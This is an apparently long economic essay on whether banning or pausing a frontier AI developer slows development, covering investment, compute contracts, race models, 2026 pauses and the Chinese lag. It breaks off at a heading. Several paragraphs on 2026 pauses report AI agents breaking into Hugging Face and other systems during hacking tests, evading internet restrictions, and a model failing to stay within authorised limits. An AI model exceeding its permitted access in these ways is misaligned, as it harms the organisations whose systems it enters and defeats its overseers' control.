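A temporary block removes only part of the profits a developer expects from a market. Suppose a developer expects equal profits in each of the next five years, and a market that provides 2 percent of them closes for four weeks. The developer loses 0.03 percent of its expected profits. At an elasticity of 1, a company that spends $7.3 billion a year on computing, as Anthropic did in 2025, would cut that budget by about $2 million. If profits are growing, a closure in the early weeks removes a smaller share of the total, so the cut would be even smaller.

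Fear of another block could matter more than the lost weeks. If investors came to see a one-in-ten chance of losing the same market for good, the expected loss would be 0.2 percent, more than six times the direct cost. Bertomeu and colleagues suspected that such a fear caused the lasting fall in some Italian shares, but those companies were mostly users of AI, and OpenAI's backers in California might not share a worry about Italian regulation.

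### Why AI may not behave like medicine

The drug studies compare categories of medicine. When the market for heart drugs grows, a company can move chemists from other diseases to heart disease, so some of the measured increase in research is work shifted from other categories. A frontier developer sells roughly the same model in every country, so if it loses the European market, it has no separate European training run to cut and no other country's model to move researchers to. Total spending on AI may therefore respond less to market size than spending on one category of drugs does.

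Competition also limits how much developers cut AI investment when they lose a market. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that new models drive customers' use and therefore its revenue. A developer that responded to losing the European market by training a weaker model could lose American customers too, so it would probably cut other spending first.

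A developer that is short of computing capacity loses less when it is shut out of a market, because it can use the capacity that served Europeans, for example, to serve customers elsewhere or to train models. As long as demand exceeds supply, losing 10 percent of its customers reduces its profits by less than 10 percent. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* lists the difficulty of securing enough computing capacity among the company's major risks.

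Dependence on outside money can make the loss of a market reduce investment more. A drug company with several successful products can pay for research out of sales, as Google can pay for AI out of advertising. A company that raises tens of billions from investors needs them to expect rapid growth. If a ban made them doubt that growth, they might withdraw more than the lost market was worth, because they would also lower their expectations for other countries.

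### Do computing contracts protect development?

The enormous investments in AI may mean that no single government can stop its development, or they may leave development vulnerable to a ban, because investors are counting on future sales, most of them in one country. Developers' contracts for computing capacity allow a partial test of these two interpretations.

At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of non-cancelable hosting and computing commitments. By early 2026 its long-term commitments of all kinds exceeded $417 billion, according to Reuters. In October Muppidi and Hirsch calculated that the contracts in Anthropic's share prospectus totaled up to $807 billion. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $475 billion for computing capacity agreements alone, most of it non-cancelable.

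The contract terms matter as much as the total amounts. The amounts below for Amazon and SpaceXAI come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and the others come from thezvi. Muppidi and Hirsch describe the exit clause.

| Supplier | Commitment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $111 billion | Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity |
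| Amazon | At least $110 billion | The same, until April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | The same |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Runs into 2029; Anthropic can end at least one deal from 2027 with 90 days' notice |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | Run to 2033 and 2034 |

A ban on sales could speed up AI development for a while. If the United States banned sales of Anthropic's models but allowed the company to keep training, Anthropic would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft $252 billion over the life of their contracts. Much of the capacity it had used to serve Americans would sit idle, and it could use some of it for training at little extra cost. The company already trains on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it would not depend on one supplier.

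If Anthropic lost the United States market, its money would limit how long it could keep operating. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the IPO added $81 billion. Its revenue over the year to September was $35 billion, and would have been about $12 billion without the United States. If the full $807 billion in contract commitments fell due evenly over ten years, the company would owe about $81 billion a year. Its reserves would cover the gap for roughly three years, not counting salaries. It could last longer by ending the contracts that allow termination, but that would also reduce its training capacity.

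The contracts thus protect development from a short ban much more than from a long one. They also bind Anthropic only as long as it can pay. Its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi. Lenders who expected the American market to stay closed would want much higher interest, if they lent at all. Anthropic's customers have made few commitments to it. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can reduce their spending at any time.

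Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, rent it computing capacity, and handled 47 percent of its sales in 2025. If the same ban stopped Americans from buying Claude, both companies would lose commissions, their stakes would fall in value, and their largest computing customer would run short of money. They have plenty of other income and might rescue Anthropic, or they might rent the capacity to someone else. The New Republic warns of wider damage, because AI companies had accounted for nearly three-quarters of the year's gains in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If investors lost confidence in one developer, they might stop funding the others as well.

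### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus a company must file before selling shares to the American public. About 94 of its pages list risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The IPO specialist Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. A company that warns of a danger is also harder to sue if the danger comes true. The warnings are therefore good evidence of how a ban could hurt the company, but not of how likely a ban is.

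Several of the risks Anthropic described to investors concern lost markets. It told them that restrictions like the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could return, last longer or spread to other models (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*). It also warned that new American rules on customers with links to China could shrink the market it can serve. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, quotes Anthropic as saying that an accident at any frontier developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business.

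Wang and Soni report that Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier. A release ban would interrupt that cadence. If a government blocked one release for three weeks, customers could keep paying for the previous model, but if it blocked every release for a year, Anthropic would have nothing new to sell while still paying for the computing capacity it needs to make new models.

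But a new model can be useful to its developer for research as well as for sales. Anthropic also tells investors, in a passage that Nolan quotes, that its models increasingly perform its research. Thezvi, after a close reading of the filing, concludes that Anthropic's business plan centers on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Frontier developers would then have a reason to keep training through a ban on sales, because each model would help make the next one, although this would not replace the lost revenue. Drug companies have no equivalent reason, since a medicine that nobody may buy does not speed up research on its successor.

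Anthropic has already lost one domestic market, the US federal government. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose. The Department of War also designated it a supply-chain risk, and a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. Yet its revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly 14 times that of a year earlier. Federal agencies probably accounted for a small part of its sales, so losing them was more like losing the market of a small country than losing the whole US market.

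The June order was a harsher test because it withdrew Anthropic's best models worldwide. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune that investors should have expected such intervention and that it had a "chilling effect" on research. He predicted that the standoff would end within 48 hours and that another would follow six weeks later, but the first lasted much longer than he expected. Anthropic was still private, so there was no public share price to show how investors reacted at the time. Five months later, investors bought $81 billion of its shares, even though the prospectus warned that the same thing could happen again. They evidently did not expect the government to keep Anthropic's models off the market for long.

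### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. On 30 November, when the company announced a six-week pretraining delay, the shares closed up 15.9 percent at $106.45. One could conclude that investors like slower development, or at least don't object to it.

The timing makes both conclusions doubtful. The shares had fallen 26.5 percent in their first four days and were already recovering along with other AI stocks, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026). By early afternoon in New York they were up 10.5 percent, while the Nasdaq Composite index had gained 1.2 percent. The German article *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists other possible causes, including rumours of high revenue in November and the addition of the shares to global MSCI indexes at the close of trading. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares,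 which may explain part of the late rise. Another German article, *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), says nobody can prove that Amodei's essay caused the rally, and notes that shares in several cybersecurity companies rose 8 to 12 percent the same day.

An economist would normally compare the day's change with how the shares usually move. Anthropic's shares had traded for less than two weeks, ranging from $73.85 to $115.10, which was too short a time to establish a usual pattern. The effect of the delay could also have been too small to see. If all of Anthropic's future profits arrived six weeks late and investors discounted them at 10 percent a year, the company would be worth 1.1 percent less. That is about $13 billion of its roughly $1.23 trillion value before that day, compared with the roughly $190 billion it gained during the day.

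That calculation leaves out customers Anthropic might lose to rivals during the delay. It also leaves out a possible benefit, since investors who fear a government crackdown after an accident may welcome extra work on safety. Either effect could be larger than $13 billion. Anthropic could reverse the delay at any time, but shareholders could not force it to, because the founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters.

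Companies that borrow to build data centres may be more vulnerable to delays. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Oracle had pushed back some data centres intended for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because it lacked workers and materials. Oracle's shares fell almost 5 percent, and those of the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Micron and Arm fell between 3 and 6 percent, according to Reuters' *Oracle verschiebt Termine für KI-Projekt*. Investors were already worried about Oracle's debt and rising costs, so the report was not the only cause. But companies that borrow to build have to pay interest whether or not a data centre is finished. A ban that made developers postpone new contracts could hurt these companies well before the developers themselves ran out of money.

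## If one developer holds back, do its rivals slow down too?

The third premise of the common argument is that if a ban holds one developer back, its rivals will carry on. They would almost certainly keep developing new models, but they might speed up or slow down. Researchers usually study how fast developers choose to go as a race for a prize. The first to arrive earns more than the others, so each has a reason to hurry. Hurrying also makes a disaster more likely, but because everyone would suffer from one, each developer bears only part of the risk that its own speed adds. Developers therefore race faster than they would choose to as a group.

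### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to each rival, where e measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

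Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (e × n),

and the teams choose complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 percent.

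Armstrong and colleagues did not calculate what happens when only one team holds back, but it can be worked out from their assumptions. If one of the two teams switches to complete safety, the other does best by raising its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82. The second team is now likely to win anyway, so it gains less from taking risks and has more to lose from a disaster. The overall chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to about 12 percent.

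This result contradicts the simplest version of the third premise, in which rivals ignore one developer's restraint. However, the teams choose only once, and the model has no dates, so it doesn't show how long a delay would last.

### Three developers and an 18-month race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds dates by modeling a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose a fixed share of their compute to use for research on more capable models. They use another 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Compute doubles every six months, and better models make research up to ten times as productive by the end of the period.

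Every month carries some risk of a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over an AI. The risk is higher when models are more capable and when they improve quickly, and it falls as safety researchers learn more. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future profits of all three. If no catastrophe happens, each developer keeps a business of some value, and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership. A developer is more likely to win the prize if it arrives early. With a one-year lead over two level rivals, its chance is 55 percent, compared with one third if all three are level.

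The central quantity is the reduction in risk from one more month of delay, which Gan calls the value of a month, V. Under a common rule, all three developers slow down together and none gains on the others. A month's delay then costs them only the wait for their profits, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month. A racing developer counts only a third of the reduction in risk, because the rest benefits its rivals, and it also gives up some of its chance of the prize. It therefore accepts the delay only if

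V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers could earn. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the figure under a common rule.

| Situation | Compute spent on research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
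|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts the full risk of its own research, and the prize still rewards speed | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| The prize no longer rewards speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

(The 37 months are calculated from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

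The second and third rows show that the prize and the shared risk reinforce each other. A developer that counts only a third of the risk it adds acts as if every gain from speed, including better odds of winning the prize, were three times as large. How much each force matters therefore depends on which is removed first. If the prize stops rewarding speed, the gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing and a common rule shrinks by 91 percent when developers still ignore most of the risk to others, but by only 39 percent when they already count the full risk of their own research. The average of these two figures is 65 percent, but it falls to 44 percent if a full-speed race has a 25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe instead of 75 percent.

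### How far do the rivals slow down?

Gan then holds one developer at a low research share and lets the other two choose their best replies. The same formula gives the arrival dates in the table, and it accounts for the compute that developers gain while they wait.

| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share | First arrival | First arrival if all three adopt that share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three adopt that share |
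|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 28 months | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 33 months | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 20 months | 69 months | 57% | 6% |

When one developer almost stops its research, its two rivals also cut theirs, from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. This slows them only a little because their compute keeps growing, so the frontier reaches the end of the takeoff period only about two months late. If the same rule applied to all three developers, the delay would be more than four years.

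A ban on one developer could make the world somewhat safer without slowing the frontier much. One developer's restraint lowers the probability of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, which is 27 percent of the reduction under the common rule. About 14 of those points would remain even if rivals did not slow down at all, because the restrained developer's own models become much less dangerous.

For small amounts of restraint, rivals may not slow down at all. When one developer holds back, each rival's chance of winning the prize rises, which has two opposite effects. A month's lead now changes the rival's odds more, because a lead matters most when the chance of winning is near one half. But the rival also has more to lose from a catastrophe. In a race between equals, the second effect is stronger, and rivals slow down, if

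prize ÷ value of the business without the prize > N × (N − 2).

In Gan's model, rivals' response depends on how much the prize is worth compared with the rest of the business. With two developers, a rival always slows down at least a little. With three, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of the business, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. Gan's main case has three developers and a prize worth exactly three times the rest of the business, so a small step back by one developer doesn't change the others' speed. A bigger prize makes every developer race faster, but it also makes rivals more likely to slow down when one developer does.

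### Open publication

According to Gan, if all developers published their research findings immediately, they would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. No developer could then get ahead, so going faster would not improve its chance of winning the prize. Each developer's research would also advance all the others, so the developer would bear the full risk that its research added.

This goes well beyond publishing the weights of finished models. A release that comes months after the discovery still gives the developer a head start, and any research it keeps secret restores part of the race. Findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Just as importantly, the model assumes that three developers that pool their findings advance no faster than one developer working alone at the same research share. In practice they would avoid repeating each other's experiments,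 so publication could speed up frontier progress even if every developer worked less hard.

### Where the model breaks down

The 18 months are an assumption that Gan took, along with the three companies and the 75 percent risk, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the 50 percent research share and set κ to the value that makes racing developers choose that share. The calculated results are the 69 months, the relative importance of the two forces and the rivals' responses.

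The method fails for some inputs. If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes developers choose a 50 percent share. Keeping κ at 0.075 produces an even faster race, with 95 percent of compute going to research. The method also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because impatience and the shared risk alone then push developers past 50 percent. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so the right figure for the model is probably higher, but nobody knows whether it is above 12 percent.

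The slow pace under a common rule depends on safety research working. If safety researchers learned nothing from a delay, it would only prolong the danger, and neither racing developers nor anyone setting a common rule would choose it. The model's payoffs also leave out income from customers during the takeoff period, which helps explain why developers are willing to cut research to 0.06 percent of their compute. Each developer chooses one research share for the whole period, so it cannot speed up when it falls behind or slow down when it sees a rival pause.

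### What more competitors do

A ban that drove one developer out of the race would leave fewer competitors. In Gan's main calculations, the takeoff period lasts 27.7 months with two developers instead of 18, and only 14.6 with four or five. However, these calculations assume that total risk at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers, so each of two developers causes half of it. If each remaining developer's research is as dangerous as before, the takeoff period with two developers is only about 20 months. Removing a competitor therefore adds between two and ten months, depending on an untested assumption about how total risk changes with the number of developers.

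*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. It finds that when the industry's total resources are fixed, adding firms makes development faster and more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks) to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well compete for the prize.

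*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago summary of the same work, is more optimistic, saying that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. A legal ban is a more convincing commitment than a voluntary pause, because the company cannot end it when a rival catches up. Rivals might therefore respond more to a ban, provided they expect the government to keep it in force.

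### Rivals that watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

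The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves, which means staying level with safety research. Their choice depends on the danger of racing, summarised as a constant hazard λ:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is worth the risk to both firms, and permanent pacing cannot last.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race.
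- If λ is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing cannot last, because a leader gains by slowing down at least briefly even if its rival races on.

The first threshold is the extra profit growth when both firms race, and the second is the extra growth when one firm races alone. In the middle range, the same firms facing the same danger can end up either racing or pacing. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a leader slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival will race no matter what, slowing down for a while leaves the leader 1.5 percent worse off than racing immediately. If the rival will stop racing once it catches up, slowing down is better for the leader.

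Even when restraint succeeds, the follower develops at top speed until it catches up with the leader, and both firms limit their pace only after that. A rival that keeps advancing after the leader pauses may therefore be exploiting the pause, or it may be catching up before it also slows down. The frontier does not advance in the meantime, because the leader has paused.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms can see each other's models only after release, one can race in private and build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, firms then keep pacing only if the gap between development and release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten that gap.

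Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information. In their example with two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival takes more risks. The results differ because their teams choose only once. Firms that watch each other over time can punish a rival for speeding up, and that threat can keep both slow.

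Experimental evidence fits this mixture of imitation and catching up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The results suggest that a developer level with the leader is more likely to copy its restraint than one that is behind, although participants were playing a simplified game, not managing billions of dollars.

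A rival is most likely to slow down if it fears a disaster, has already caught up and can verify that the other developer is holding back. It is most likely to keep racing, or speed up, if it is behind, doubts the danger or expects the pause to end soon.

### After the 2023 letter

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No major developer announced such a pause.

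OpenAI was then the leader, and Altman's statement that it was not training GPT-5 did not stop its rivals. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. In November, Altman told the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5.

These events only weakly support the third premise. OpenAI had not promised to hold back and kept improving GPT-4, so its rivals had no reason to think it would stop advancing if they slowed down.

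### Pauses and delays in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, in a new version of its safety policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change shows that Anthropic did not expect rivals to stop just because it did, and that it was unwilling to let them pass it.

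*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, says that a later pledge by Anthropic to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. The post also describes a longer delay, in which Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Anthropic's chief executive later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, rivals used the time to catch up. But Anthropic was holding back a finished model, so its own research may not have slowed.

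OpenAI's pauses followed its own failures. In July, its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, stayed on hold until 28 August. After another agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September, the company said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

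In the same period, Anthropic paused certain external tests of its models' hacking skills and stopped using riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Both companies were probably reacting to similar problems of their own, rather than one following the other, because Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

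In September the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Anthropic's call to slow the frontier. TechRadar noted at the time that none of the companies supporting the idea had named a model it would delay. Anthropic and Google kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and said that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents.

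On 30 November, Anthropic announced its six-week pretraining delay to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision. The company called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

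The delay is hard to assess because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts. Tech Trenches still believes that the company postponed something, because Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October about a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Even with a six-week delay, Anthropic could make more progress over the year than it did in the previous one. WPXI reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

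### Why the record cannot settle the matter

There are only a handful of cases, and none was a ban. The companies chose when to pause, for how long and which work to exempt, so they probably chose pauses that would do them little harm. A rival that expects a pause to end within weeks has little reason to change its plans, but it might respond differently to a ban lasting years.

Release dates are weak evidence of how rivals reacted. All four Gemini models came out before Anthropic's announcement on 30 November, so Google cannot have released them in response to it. Google had probably trained them months before release, and before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If Google slowed its training in December because of Anthropic's delay, outsiders might not notice until well into 2027.

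There is also no comparison group like the French programmers in the studies of Italy's block. Frontier developers all compete with one another, so none can be used to measure how fast the others would have worked if Anthropic had not paused. A rival that kept its pace may have ignored the pause, or it may have dropped a plan to speed up. Rivals kept releasing models while one developer held back, but the record doesn't show whether they slowed down a little.

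### Does good practice spread?

The main argument against the third premise comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that a responsible developer can start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its good practices because they want the same employees and customers. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, he writes, and many chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

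This mechanism is plausible, since frontier developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But the evidence is one executive's account of his own company, without figures or named examples. Anthropic also benefits if people believe its presence at the frontier makes the industry safer. The blogger thezvi adds that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

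Amodei also acknowledges that while a leading company can do more to move others towards better practices, its lead also speeds up the field. thezvi thinks this is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards more powerful AI while encouraging them to be more careful.

The best documented case of imitation concerns outside evaluators. Anthropic promised in September to let them work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. The White House accord later that month recommended similar steps. But thezvi reports that neither company has fully delivered what it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Hosting evaluators also takes a developer little time compared with postponing a training run. A company may copy a rival's inspections to attract recruits but still refuse to copy a delay that could lose it the lead.

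Evaluators could still make it easier for rivals to match a developer's delay. If evaluators confirmed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining until January, Google and OpenAI would not have to take Anthropic's word for it. According to Fudenberg and Koh's results, this confirmation would make mutual restraint easier to sustain, but only if the companies already thought racing was dangerous enough to want restraint.

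## If one country stops, how much time does the world gain?

The common argument's fourth premise is that if one country holds its developers back, developers in other countries carry on. A ban in the United States would almost certainly not stop Chinese developers, but they are behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. If American developers stopped, the frontier would not advance until somebody else caught up, so a ban could gain time even if the premise is true. The time gained depends on how far behind the followers are, how fast they progress with nobody ahead of them, and how quickly the leader recovers if the ban ends.

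### How a national ban leaks

Climate economists call it leakage when a carbon tax in one country pushes emissions into another. AI development can leak too, and most of that leakage would not require anyone to move. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai already train large models in China with their own researchers and computing capacity, and an American ban would not bind them.

Developers could also leave. A small company can do this within months. Manus, a start-up that sells AI agents, for example, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. A frontier developer would find it much harder, because its data centres can't move and few countries have enough spare computing capacity to replace them. Researchers can move more easily, and the knowledge they took with them would speed up progress at companies already abroad. A developer that needed a year to re-establish itself elsewhere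 would delay the frontier about as much as one that paused for a year, unless a follower overtook it in the meantime.

Open-weight models are the hardest way around a ban to block, because no government can withdraw them once they are published. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, users can remove a published model's safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. After an American ban, engineers in any country could start from such a model instead of training one from scratch. But these models trail the frontier, so engineers would still need the computing capacity to train one past the point where the Americans stopped. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 also come mostly from China, so this route largely overlaps with competition from existing Chinese developers.

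### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A lag of seven months on this index means an American model reached the same score seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists results on hacking and on a test that uses 60 photos of IKEA furniture during assembly. AISI measures only hacking, with 70 short tasks and a smaller number of long simulated attacks on computer networks. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields.

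| Measured by | Which models trail | What the test covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese behind American | General capability (ECI) | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight behind closed | General capability (ECI) | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier | Five fields | About 8 months |
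| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro behind closed | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight behind closed | Furniture assembly photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 behind closed | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The shortest estimate, four months, probably makes the followers look closer than they are. Epoch AI also reports that gap as 8 points on the index, which would take almost seven months to gain at the 14 points a year it estimates for the frontier since September 2024. The two figures differ because the frontier moves in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that score. Three days after Kimi came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. That put Kimi more than six months behind at the average rate of progress, though only five months behind by the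 calendar. The scores are also uncertain, and Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi runs from 148 to 159.

The lag also depends on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in the five fields CAISI tested but only five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks. On AISI's main long simulation, it did worse than a model that was released seven months earlier and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability. AISI warns against using its results to draw conclusions about other capabilities or to predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in closed ones. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

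All of these estimates compare released models, but development delay depends on when a model is built. American developers often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. For this reason, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, adds two months to Epoch's estimate of seven. The true lag at the end of 2026 is therefore probably between six and nine months.

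### What a permanent stop is worth

Suppose the leader stops today and a follower is L months behind. After L months the follower reaches the leader's present level. The next level of interest is one that the leader would have reached in x months. The follower's pace relative to the leader's old pace is r, so it needs another x/r months and arrives after L + x/r. The leader would have arrived after x, which makes the delay

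D = L + x/r − x = L + x(1/r − 1).

Suppose the leading country stops 12 months before it would have reached some capability level, and the next country needs 6 months to catch up to where the leader stopped. If the follower then continues at the leader's old pace, it reaches that level 6 months later than the leader would have. If it continues at 70 percent of that pace, the delay is about 11 months.

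| Lag | Delay if r = 1 | Delay if r = 0.7 | Delay if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 9 months | 16 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 11 months | 18 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 14 months | 21 months |

(All for a level 12 months ahead.)

If the follower advances as fast as the leader would have (r = 1), the delay equals the lag at every future capability level. If the follower is slower, the delay is longer for more advanced levels. With a lag of 6 months and r = 0.7, a level the leader would have reached in two years arrives about 16 months late. The follower's pace therefore soon matters more than the lag, although researchers have measured the lag far more often.

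The formula also caps the time gained from a milder slowdown by one country. If the leader works at two thirds of its old pace, it takes 18 months to reach the level it would have reached in 12. A follower that starts 6 months behind and keeps its full pace gets there at the same time, so slowing the leader further would not delay that level any more. Anthropic's chief executive accepts this limit, saying that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" of American companies over authoritarian regimes (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

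In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If those levels are 12 months away and followers trail the United States by 7 months, a stop by the United States alone would gain one year only if followers slowed to about 70 percent of the American pace, and two years only if they slowed to about 40 percent. The last step of his plan is coordination with other governments, including authoritarian ones, so it does not rely on the United States alone.

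### When the leader comes back

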